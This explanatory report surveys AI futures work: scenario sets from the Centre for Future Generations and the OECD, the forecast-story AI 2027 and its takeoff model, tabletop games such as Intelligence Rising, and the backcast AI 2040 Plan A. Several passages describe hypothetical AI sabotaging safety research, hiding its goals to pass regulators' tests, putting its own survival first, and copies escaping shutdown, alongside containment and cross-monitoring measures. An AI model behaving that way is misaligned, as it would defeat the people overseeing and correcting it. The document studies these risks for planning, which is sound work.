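Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, started from more factors for the set they published in *Advanced AI* in July 2025. According to the Centre's account of the method, the team identified 25 parameters that could alter major policy or investment decisions, then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped public backlash as too far "upstream", because backlash matters mainly through its effects on other factors, and job loss as too far "downstream", because job loss depends largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The UK team later gave job loss an axis of its own, which risks counting one cause twice but makes visible an outcome that ministers care about.

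Each of the nine parameters is a yes/no question:

- Can AI agents reliably do the multi-step tasks common in low-to-average paid jobs?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times faster?
- Do guardrails prevent large-scale misuse?
- Is there a method that keeps AI systems to their developers' goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
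- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Can the public download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations? (Models that anyone can download and run are called open-weight.)
- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched large projects to beat each other in AI?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, agreed binding limits on AI development?

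Nine yes/no answers give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. Ruling out one pair of answers fixes two of the nine and leaves seven free, so it removes 2⁷, or 128. The Centre lists four exclusions:

- **A US–China race without automated AI research.** The team thought that governments would not make AI a top security priority without the rapid gains that automated research brings.
- **No reliable alignment method and no automated AI research.** Alignment matters less, the team argued, if AI systems stay weaker.
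- **Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse.** The team found this pair less relevant to policy.
- **A clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, without an international agreement.** This rule involves three answers, so on its own it would remove only 64 combinations.

The exclusions overlap, so the total removed is less than their sum. The first two remove 128 combinations each but share 64, so together they reduce the set from 512 to 320. The rule on open-weight models removes a quarter of what is left, leaving 240, and the rule on front-runners removes an eighth of that, leaving 210. The listed rules therefore account for a little over half of the reduction. The team then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten archetypes, deciding by discussion which were "must-have" and which were small variations on the same story.

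Twenty experts then commented on the drafts. The resulting five scenarios, each with two endings, were a plateau, a world dominated by large AI companies, international diplomacy, an arms race and a take-off. In one ending of the plateau scenario, a very large training run in 2027 brings poor returns. In the other, it brings better returns, but cyberattacks then hold back progress. The team had assumed that the arms race would end in open conflict, but in response to the experts' comments it added a second ending in which rival powers settle into a long standoff.

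The four exclusions are judgements of different kinds. The rule on front-runners is almost a matter of logic, while the rule on the US–China race is a disputable prediction about how governments behave. The Centre left out the case of harmless open-weight models "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse is more useful for planning and the team wanted a manageable set. Readers therefore can't assume that the set covers what is probable. If a minister used it to test a ban on powerful open-weight models, every world containing such models would also contain large-scale misuse, so the ban would look good whatever its real merits. The Centre's notation for this rule also seems to contain a slip, since it names the opposite pair, open models with failed guardrails. Teams have good reason to publish their exclusions, because few readers would notice them from the finished stories alone.

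In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations says it chose its scenarios partly because they were thought-provoking and diverse. It considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to take each possibility seriously. Morphological analysis doesn't require leaving likelihoods out. *AI Alternative Futures*, a call for participants in a survey on AI risk, asked them to rate separate elements of possible futures so that the organisers could map likelihood and impact across the combinations.

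### Sorting futures by pace or by technical route

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, built its scenarios around one main factor, the pace of AI progress. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four trajectories, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They reviewed the research, interviewed nine technical experts and extended past trends. They give arguments for and against each trajectory, along with a historical parallel. For a stall, the parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off.

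One of the trends is the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. This length had been doubling about every seven months. The scenarios assume that each doubling will take 30% longer than the one before if progress slows, and 10% less time if it accelerates. Starting from a seven-month doubling, task length would double fewer than five times in the 57 months from October 2025 to mid-2030 if progress slows, about eight times if it continues at the same rate, and about 16 times if it accelerates. Tasks would become roughly 26, 280 or 60,000 times longer, respectively. Modest-looking assumptions therefore produce very different futures, which are not evenly spaced as the trajectories' names suggest.

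In the OECD paper's lowest trajectory, progress stalls and AI in 2030 can complete software tasks of about four hours. That projection quickly became outdated. The Government Office for Science reports that AI had already reached 12 hours by February 2026, the month the paper appeared.

Hobbs and colleagues also score each trajectory on nine abilities, from language to robotics, where 5 is roughly human level. The main trajectories assume that the abilities keep improving at their present relative rates. Eight variants relax this assumption, such as "Forgetful AI", which is creative but learns poorly on the job, and "Digital-Only AI", which remains clumsy in the physical world. Nine five-point scales allow nearly two million profiles, so the variants are a small selection. The authors give no probabilities, but the levels their experts expected for 2030 matched the middle two of the four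 main trajectories. Treating all four as equally likely therefore departs from the experts' expectations, although all the experts thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

Researchers at Google DeepMind sort futures by how AI would improve. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, start from human-level AGI and ask how it could lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they describe as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They discuss four routes:

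- **Scaling.** Developers keep adding computing power and data and building larger models. This is the only route with past data to which forecasters can fit a model, but nobody knows how far greater scale will keep producing new abilities.
- **A new paradigm.** Researchers replace today's designs or training methods with something quite different, which is nearly impossible to predict.
- **Groups of AI agents.** Many human-level systems work together and achieve more than any one of them could, as a research institute does with its staff. Developers might organise such groups, or they might form through markets.
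- **Recursive improvement.** AI speeds up its own development in a feedback loop, which could explode or peter out.

These are not four rival scenarios, since all the routes can be open at once and progress on one can speed up another. They are closer to the factors with which a morphological analysis begins. The paper also lists seven possible bottlenecks:

- a shortage of good data
- demand for money, chips and energy that grows too fast
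- limits to neural networks
- research that becomes harder as the easy discoveries run out
- an inability to form new concepts beyond those that people have taught
- a lack of ways to evaluate superhuman systems
- a deliberate slowdown

If a team treated each route as open or closed and each bottleneck as serious or not, it would have 2,048 (2¹¹) combinations to sort. It would also have to add the questions that the UK and the Centre put first, such as who controls the systems and whether governments cooperate.

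### Stress-testing a policy

Once they have a set of scenarios, officials can stress-test a policy by asking, for each scenario, whether the policy still works, where it fails, who gains or loses, and what would have to change. They then look for changes that help in several scenarios. The Government Office for Science also advises them to separate what they can do now from what depends on influencing others.

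The Office describes how England's health department adapted the set. The department assumed that AI would become highly capable and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It extended each scenario further into the future and interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI companies about the results. This made the scenarios more relevant to hospitals and care homes, but without Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the department could not use the set to find out which of its plans would fail if AI improved more slowly than expected.

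Suppose ministers propose a licence for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. From 2028, no company could offer such a system in Britain unless a regulator had tested and approved it. The aim is to prevent serious misuse and loss of control.

| Scenario | How the licence performs | What ministers might change |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | It works but prevents little, because existing defences contain most harm. Delays could discourage firms that are already slow to adopt AI. | Add a quick procedure for low-risk uses |
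| Open Frontier | It fails. Criminals can download capable models, remove the safeguards and never deal with the regulator. | Spend more on cyber-defence |
| Augmented Growth | It works well, because allies share safety standards. | Accept test results from allies |
| Transformation Economy | The main systems pass, but the worst harm is unemployment, which the licence does not address. Two US companies supply most users, so refusing either a licence would be very costly. | Prepare separate policies on jobs and tax; keep essential services able to run without either supplier |
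| Take-Off | It fails dangerously. The leading system hides its goals, so it could pass the tests and gain the public's trust. | Limit AI control of critical systems, even for licensed AI; keep manual back-ups |

Some of the changes help in more than one scenario. Better cyber-defence would be valuable in Open Frontier and also in Transformation Economy, where serious misuse continues. Services that can run without their AI supplier would help in Transformation Economy, in Take-Off, and even in Augmented Growth, where many workers can't do their jobs when the systems fail. Ministers could begin on both before they know how AI will develop.

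The DeepMind routes also show a weakness in the threshold itself. A limit on training operations suits a future in which progress comes from scaling, but it would miss smaller systems that are each below the limit and powerful together. It would also weaken as training methods improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁷ operations in 2028 would need about 4 × 10²⁵ in 2031, far below the limit. The regulator would do better to license systems according to what they can do.

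The licence works in two of the five scenarios, but this does not mean it has a 40% chance of success, because nobody has estimated how likely each scenario is. Ministers can still use the test to work out how likely a scenario would have to be for a precaution to be worth its price. Suppose extra cyber-defence costs £50 million whatever happens, and would prevent £1 billion of damage in a world like Open Frontier and none in any other. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of such a world is above 5%. Ministers would have to judge separately whether the chance is that high, because the scenario set does not include probabilities.

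## How are step-by-step stories of AI development written and played out?

Sets of contrasting scenarios usually include little detail about how one year leads to the next. To provide that detail, some AI researchers write a single detailed timeline, and others turn such a timeline into a game.

### One year at a time

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) for a workshop on short future histories. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as if it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and carried on year by year. He meant to continue until the story reached a utopia, human extinction or some other drastic end, but the published version stops at 2026.

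One thread of the story shows how later steps depend on earlier ones. In 2025, AI systems learn to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, as well as human experts. To get there, developers combine a large general-purpose model with the kind of training that suits game-playing AI, and build a website where a million people play. In 2026, they use the same technique to make AI assistants that do valuable work. Investors pour in money, and chips run short just when manufacturers thought they had caught up with demand. Because the assistants rely on the technique used for Diplomacy, a reader who doubts the Diplomacy step has reason to doubt the assistants too.

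Most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, so Kokotajlo worked forwards instead. He also thought experts discussed AI too abstractly, in terms of growth rates or the number of competing projects. He thought a concrete example could show that an idea was more or less plausible than it had seemed. He admired the researcher Paul Christiano's short accounts of how AI might go wrong, but wanted dates, durations and numbers.

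Writing the story made Kokotajlo painfully aware of how little he knew. At several points he found a step implausible, could think of nothing better, and moved on. He expected real events to diverge quickly from the story, and challenged anyone who later held this against him to produce a story they had written in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. This is a fair way to compare storytellers, but an official deciding what to rely on might also want to compare the story with less detailed forecasts.

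### Writing *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, left, and now runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the same method to describe the arrival of superintelligence. They wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again.

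Eli Lifland, a co-author, described the work in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). He wrote most of the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, and Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

The team made its computing forecast early and put the numbers almost directly into the story. It listed several hypotheses about the goals AI systems would have and used the one it thought most likely. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding and how fast it would improve afterwards came late, when moving the main events by a year would have meant rewriting much of the text. They helped the team space out the milestones, but Lifland said they mostly explain the team's reasoning. The story is therefore not the output of the models published with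 it. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people also influenced it.

A story written period by period will include too few unlikely events if the writer always chooses the most likely next step. Lifland gave the example of an event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. The writer would leave it out every month, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The team tried to allow for this, and Lifland thinks it should probably have included more strange events.

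The story splits into two endings in late 2027. The leading American company has found signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research, but a Chinese rival is only months behind. A committee of company leaders and officials votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, which works.

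The team says it reached the race ending without aiming for it. It then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome, which is close to the backwards method that Kokotajlo had criticised in 2021. The team also tried to write a version in which people had enough time even if making AI safe took much longer than two or three months, but it could not find a way for international politics to allow this that seemed realistic. Lifland also worried that a single ending would make the team look more certain than it was. The group, the AI Futures Project, has since written *AI 2040*, a story that is openly a recommendation.

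### From coding agents to superintelligence

The main causal chain in *AI 2027* is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development, starting with agents that write code.

In the story's account of 2025, coding agents sometimes save programmers days of work but are unreliable. OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the field, builds data centres for a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ computing operations, 200 times as many as GPT-4. This step assumes the company can get enough chips, electricity and money, and Dean's computing forecast supports it. By early 2026, OpenBrain makes software progress 1.5 times as fast with AI as it would with people alone.

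In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder" by March 2027. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* defines this as a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the forecast's methods extrapolates the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, the same kind of trend the OECD used for its scenarios. This method assumes that success on increasingly long test tasks will carry over to an engineer's real work. A version posted to a research forum, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027*, also assumes no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown, and no major disruption to supplies.

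In the next supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) take March 2027 as given. They set out four milestones and estimate how long people would need to get from each to the next without help from AI or extra computing power for training. They then estimate how much AI would speed up the work. A speed-up of five means that one week of research with AI achieves as much software progress as five weeks without it.

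| Milestone | Date in the race ending | Speed-up from AI | Median time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years, with a separate 15% chance of no gap at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher: as good as the best human researcher, but faster and cheap to copy | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
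| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 times | – |

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make research only five times faster, even though it would take over the programming and make that roughly 100 times faster. They divide research into choosing experiments and carrying them out, and people would still have to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and discuss the results. If programming takes half of a project's time and nothing else changes, the project becomes only about twice as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 2). For faster programming alone to make it five times faster, programming would have to take up about 80% of the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore count several kinds of saving, including a company's freedom to choose different projects when programmers are no longer scarce. They assume that a company can reorganise its research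 around plentiful code without a matching increase in chips.

The AI Futures Project has since lowered its estimate of how much AI affects research before coding is fully automated (*AI Futures Model*, 2025).

To become a superhuman researcher, a superhuman coder needs "research taste", the judgement to pick experiments worth running. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder already has it, or very nearly. They give a 55% chance that developers could teach it with better training tasks, and a 30% chance that it requires a scientific advance. Teaching it could be difficult because it is harder for a computer to check whether a study contributes much to its field than whether a program passes its tests.

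Four years of human work would take nearly ten months at five times the speed and about two months at 25 times. Because the speed-up grows along the way, the authors' simulation gives a median of just under four months. Four forecasters from another group, FutureSearch, estimated the gap at six to seven months.

The split between coding and taste is important to the story. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, treats them as one skill in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its model can therefore estimate when AI will automate research but not how quickly superintelligence would follow. METR accepts that progress after automation could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste made research far more efficient. Someone who doubts that taste can improve that much could accept the coding milestones in *AI 2027* and still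 reject its final months.

In those months, AI does what would have taken people decades. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI can reach superintelligence through better software, without waiting for more chips. They focus on software because developers can use a new algorithm almost immediately, while a new chip takes a long time to produce in quantity. They allow for discoveries becoming harder, which is partly why the times in the table's last column grow so long. The 25-fold speed-up is based mainly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that the forecast depends heavily on intuitive judgement.

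The loop also drives the story's politics. In early 2027 China steals OpenBrain's model because it is close to automating coding. The theft narrows the American lead, so the committee that votes later in the year has little time. This part of the story assumes that no AI company can protect its systems against a determined state, an assumption that Dean's security forecast supports.

### The case for detail, and the case against

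Kokotajlo and colleagues complain that claims about the future are often too vague to check. They say they aim to predict accurately, not to give advice. They call the task impossible, like predicting how a third world war would go if it began in 2027, but point out that the US military still finds it useful to game out a war over Taiwan. Writing a full scenario made them notice questions they had missed, and specific predictions let others judge years later who was right.

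The writer of a month-by-month story soon has to decide, for example, whether AI will have the research taste to choose experiments or will only run them, which a general claim that AI will speed up AI research can leave open. AI Futures Project's *About Us* also invites people to challenge the choices in its scenario, offering $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed the scenario, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative.

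Critics worry that the same detail makes weak steps in a scenario hard to see. Avin warns in a survey that fiction writers need to entertain, and that there is no reason to expect an entertaining story to be a good guide to the future. *AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story, and a gifted writer was asked to make it fun to read. Lifland considers it an advantage that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument. But a skilled writer can make every step feel equally real, including those with little support.

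In the story, the step from a superintelligent AI researcher to full superintelligence takes one month. *Takeoff Forecast* gives an 80% range of 2.4 years to a million years for how long people would need to make that step. The story also gives its AI systems one set of goals, which Lifland recalled the team thinking were perhaps 10% or 20% likely. The story alone does not show how unsure its authors were about either point.

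Another objection is that research can go only as fast as its slowest step. An AI system might write perfect code and still spend most of its time waiting for chips. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher must match the best people at the whole job, so no missing skill can hold it back. But it would still have to wait for chips, and the speed-ups of 25, 250 and 2,000 are only as accurate as the guesses about that wait. Readers can find this weakness in the supplements within minutes, so the detail helps people who check the reasoning much more than people who read only the story.

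### How a tabletop exercise works

A story's author decides what every character does, but in a tabletop exercise a different player controls each rival. *Intelligence Rising*, the game that grew out of Avin's survey, is the best documented example for AI. Avin and two researchers from Oxford tried out an unstructured version in July 2017, and a larger group added rules in 2019. The *Intelligence Rising* page from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Avin worked, lists five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game.

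Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, explain the rules. Four teams usually represent the US government, the Chinese government and a technology company from each country. Each turn covers about two years and goes roughly like this:

1. The teams negotiate, in public or in private.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research effort among possible AI technologies. It can keep either choice secret.
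3. All the teams commit themselves before they learn what the others have done.
4. The facilitator decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for budget, military strength, cyber power and "soft power", meaning influence.
5. The facilitator describes the new state of the world, including any harm that new AI products have caused.

Teams can take only two actions, so they must set priorities. A US team that uses both on winning an election has none left for regulating AI. A chart shows which technologies depend on which, with "radically transformative AI" at the top. Such AI would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe, and earlier safety research can improve the odds.

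Secrecy makes the game very different from a discussion. Suppose the Microsoft team signs a treaty to stop advancing AI until safety research catches up. The facilitator then privately asks each team whether it will comply and tells it how hard cheating would be, given the treaty's inspections. Microsoft secretly keeps advancing its AI. Meanwhile, the Chinese team uses one of its actions to try to hack Microsoft's systems. If the attack succeeds, China learns of the cheating and gains the research, and other players may not find out until a crisis begins.

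The facilitator has a lot of power, because players can attempt almost anything and someone has to rule on the actions no rulebook covers. In larger military wargames, a separate group of adjudicators, called a white cell, can make these rulings. Such games may last several days and take a year to plan. *Intelligence Rising* takes an afternoon, and one person can run it.

### What happened in 43 games

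Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences, with 20 to 60 players each. The other 38 had 4 to 20 players, usually 8 to 12. The paper doesn't give the total number of players, but these ranges imply between about 250 and 1,060, counting repeat players once for each game they played.

Technology companies almost always raced one another when research was public. Players stole AI systems or research secrets in nearly every game, and teams that had neglected security often discovered near the end that their lead was gone. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. In about a third of the most recent games, China needed chips, so it invaded Taiwan and seized its chip factories. Losing access to these factories slowed AI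 progress but did not stop it.

Teams agreed to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one important team broke the agreement. The facilitators explicitly offered teams the chance to delay deployment in almost every game, but no team delayed because of an imminent safety concern. Games went better when states cooperated, or when players paused development before reaching AGI, though even then the ending typically depended on a dice roll.

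The games made the facilitators more worried that an AI race could lead to war, a concern that Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) also reports. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, as long as an agreement protected the independence of Western countries.

These findings come from the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so phrases such as "most games" are impressions rather than counts. A fourth author, who had run none of the games, had each facilitator list observations separately before comparing them. This was a sensible precaution, but the three had been exchanging lessons for years.

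### Starting in the middle of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than 30 times, with hundreds of people, including staff from leading AI companies, congressional aides and journalists. Each game takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 players. Players pick up the story in April 2027, when an American company has a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy.

The organisers chose this date because it is the last point in the story that they consider "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They thought major government intervention was unlikely before then, but expected governments to consider extreme measures afterwards. Later events in *AI 2027*, including the fastest part of the research loop, are therefore more speculative. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, advertises a newer version of the game that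 begins in January 2028.

Most games end with superintelligence, which only sometimes follows human intentions. Every game has included cyberattacks, some have included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated into a world war.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI. About a dozen people took part, in roles that included a US president, a chief of staff and a single representative of the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and AI improved at the speed set out in *AI 2027*. Adler rolled dice to determine what the AI wanted. It was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Adler admits that a superintelligence would plan better than a human player can, so a game in which people outwit the AI is weak evidence that they could do so in reality.

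### Why do the games end alike?

If 30 groups reach similar endings, that may be because they all played by the same rules and the players had a lot in common. The endings don't necessarily show how governments and companies would behave.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed *Intelligence Rising* so that companies get ahead of governments unless the governments act early. They then observed that government policy was usually too slow. They also made technology advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, to show players that progress might surprise them. Real progress later turned out closer to the game's pace than they had foreseen. Military and cyber power count towards winning, which encourages teams to build them up. US teams that tried to nationalise a company had to pass extra checks representing Congress and the courts, so the rules made nationalisation likely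 to work better for China, as it did.

In the *AI 2027* exercise, a successful theft has already happened when play begins, and the organisers fix the speed of AI progress. The many games that end in superintelligence therefore can't confirm that progress will be so fast. The reasoning can also become circular, because earlier exercises helped shape *AI 2027*, and the story now supplies the opening of new ones. Similarly, if dice decide whether the AI has dangerous goals, the share of games with a dangerous AI depends on the odds the designers chose.

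At least 39 of the 43 *Intelligence Rising* games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. All five conference games took place within the effective altruism movement, whose members often worry about AI risk. Of the 35 games that were not fully remote, 34 took place in Europe or the United States, so the people playing the Chinese government were mostly Westerners. The facilitators found that players portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, but this may reflect the players more than China. Even American players struggled to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one.

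Sometimes the players' opinions settle the ending. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game in which AI experts and former officials shut down a rogue system by unplugging servers around the world. This took months, and by then copies had escaped. At the end, the players largely agreed that the AI would find a way to win, but they never had to play this out.

The players' backgrounds are a less likely explanation for their refusal to delay deployment, since many of them cared about AI safety, which should have made them more willing to wait. The rules may still explain it, because teams score by winning and players know the session will end in a few hours. Designers could test this by running the same game with a reward for waiting, or without telling players which turn is the last.

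Designers can reduce these problems in some ways. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with a major new rule from 2023, so that their findings would come from broadly the same game. They want other teams to design and run AI games, and people from other parts of the world to play. Separate surveys and interviews are meant to check the facilitators' impressions of how the game affects people. In the *AI 2027* exercise, the AI's goals are chosen by rolling dice, which at least keeps the facilitator from picking them to suit a favourite story.

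Another approach gives some of the facilitator's work to AI. *Scaling wargaming for global catastrophic risks with AI* describes a tool in which language models list the possible results of a player's action and give each a weight. The software picks one result at random according to the weights, and another model works it into the narrative. The weights are at least written down, so others can dispute them. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a platform on which language models can take part in open-ended wargames themselves.

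Automation could make it practical to play a game hundreds of times and change one rule at a time, which human groups rarely have time for, but it would not solve the problem of similar players. If one language model plays every role in 500 games, and that model tends to predict escalation, the results will look far more certain than they are.

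## How are desirable AI futures worked out, and who decides what is desirable?

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* forwards from the present and did not like the outcome. People who already know what future they want often plan backwards from it to the present, a method called backcasting. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, coined the term in 1982 for energy policy, where forecasts mostly extended the trends that governments hoped to change.

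A group can do it in four steps:

1. Specify the end state and its date, precisely enough for people to agree later on whether it exists.
2. List what must be true for the end state to exist, and strike out anything that is merely convenient.
3. Order these conditions backwards in time, asking what has to be in place before each one.
4. Stop on reaching something that somebody can decide today.

Suppose American officials meet in December 2026 and choose an end state in which, by the end of 2035, neither the United States nor China can carry out a large AI training run without the other finding out within a day. They might produce the following chain (the dates are invented).

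| Date | What must be true | Why it has to come by then |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2035 | Each government can detect the other's large training runs within a day | This is the end state |
| 2033 | Monitoring devices work in every large data centre | Experts on both sides need two years to look for ways to cheat |
| 2031 | A treaty is in force, and new data centres have the devices built in | Fitting the devices to older centres takes time |
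| 2029 | Each government knows where nearly all its AI chips are | Neither will sign a treaty that leaves out an unknown number of chips |
| 2027 | A prototype device works | Negotiators need something to show each other |
| December 2026 | The US government pays for the prototype and warns companies that it may become compulsory | Officials can decide this now |

The officials should ask of each row whether the end state could exist without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, made a similar check in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. When the interviewer suggested that a US–China slowdown would need technology that does not yet exist at scale, Kokotajlo answered that inspectors could visit data centres today and check by hand that the chips are off. He said monitoring devices would only reduce the cost, though by a lot, because the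 chips could keep serving customers. In the example, the devices are therefore necessary only if the officials also want AI companies to stay in business. If they do, they should add that to the end state.

A backcast shows that a route exists but doesn't show that anyone will take it. The table has five links, and if each had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be about 33% (0.8⁵). Somebody also has to choose the end state, and that choice depends on whose values count, as does the choice of "preferable" futures in a cone.

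### AI 2040: Plan A

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, its longest attempt to describe a future it wants. The six authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction, though they think it plausible enough to aim for. In the story, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Plan A is only partly a backcast, because its good outcome was chosen in advance but its story is told forwards, year by year, as in *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains that under the scenario's rules American leaders make only good decisions, while everyone else behaves realistically and sometimes tries to thwart them. Kokotajlo advises readers to treat the key recommendations as recommendations and nearly everything else as a prediction of what would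 follow from them.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise the same interview, list four principles behind the plan. Governments should buy time by banning runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Companies should publish how they train their models, which the authors call total research transparency. More companies and countries should catch up with the leaders. And the build-up of computing power should be reversible. The story applies these principles roughly as follows:

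- **2027 and 2028.** Washington begins with smaller measures, such as tracking chips and hiring AI experts. AI dominates the presidential election of 2028.
- **2029.** The new president makes a deal with China. Developers stop advancing AI for about six months while the two governments set up their checks.
- **Early 2030s.** Companies resume training, in data centres that both governments can monitor. The governments set a ceiling on AI's abilities and raise it at the same rate in both countries.
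- **Mid-2030s.** They hold AI at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend.
- **2040.** Once experts are very sure that the systems are aligned, governments give AI the final say over the most dangerous powers, such as nuclear weapons. People still make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

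The deal must work even if both sides try to cheat. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so inspectors can track new chips from the factory. Most existing chips sit in enormous data centres, and inspectors can trace many of the others through sales records. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of them. AI companies publish their methods but withhold their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a secret project could use a stolen or downloaded model to start an intelligence explosion.

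In the scenario's mid-2030s, safety depends mainly on containment. The AI systems run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a system out would take decades, and AI from rival companies and countries monitors what they do. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the governments stop short of building one.

During this "slowdown", the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. A "citizen's dividend" replaces lost wages. Astral Codex Ten puts it at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for the falling price of most goods.

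The authors give three reasons for not waiting much longer than 2040. Arms-control treaties tend to collapse within a few decades. A government that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might secretly reach superintelligence in somewhat more than ten years. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous system that now needs a data centre the size of a town might one day run on university equipment, where no inspector could find it.

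### The plans the president does not choose

The president in the story could have chosen differently in 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists the other branches:

- **Plan B, Fight China:** the United States sabotages rival projects to gain time.
- **Plan C, Burn the Lead:** the leading developers spend their lead on safety, roughly as in *AI 2027* but with a little more awareness of the danger.
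- **Plan D, Race:** companies go as fast as they can.
- **Plan S, Shut It All Down:** governments stop the development of more capable AI.

The scenario also includes branches in which Plan A itself goes wrong, either because China runs a secret project or because regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake. It describes mistaken approval as the most likely way for the plan to fail, especially in its first years.

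They are sympathetic to Plan S, and the choice between A and S depends on how long a US–China agreement could last. If it could last for many decades, stopping would be safer. If it would probably collapse within ten years, the world would be back in a race and would have gained little from the pause, so the governments should use the time to build AI that can help with alignment. Kokotajlo would consider switching to Plan S if there were good evidence that such deals last. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, propose an agreement of this kind. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people would keep the safe AI applications they already have. Their colleague Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written,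 but thinks that trying it might produce the evidence that persuades leaders to stop.

### Could it happen?

The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. Together these figures imply a 4–17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo defended recommending what would be good even to an audience that will probably not listen. That is a reasonable defence, but officials also need to know what to do in the 80–95% of cases where no such plan is adopted.

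Many critics' first objection concerns China. Some whom Mowshowitz quotes think China would accept equality with the United States but never a treaty that made it permanently second, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. In the story, the United States starts with about 80% of the world's AI computing power and China with 8%. By 2040 they have 35% and 20%, so China gains a great deal but still finishes behind. The authors reply that China would do worse without a deal, because the American lead would keep growing. This argument is weaker if China catches up on its own. Kokotajlo now wishes the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies first, because an offer from a country that had already accepted limits at home would be more convincing.

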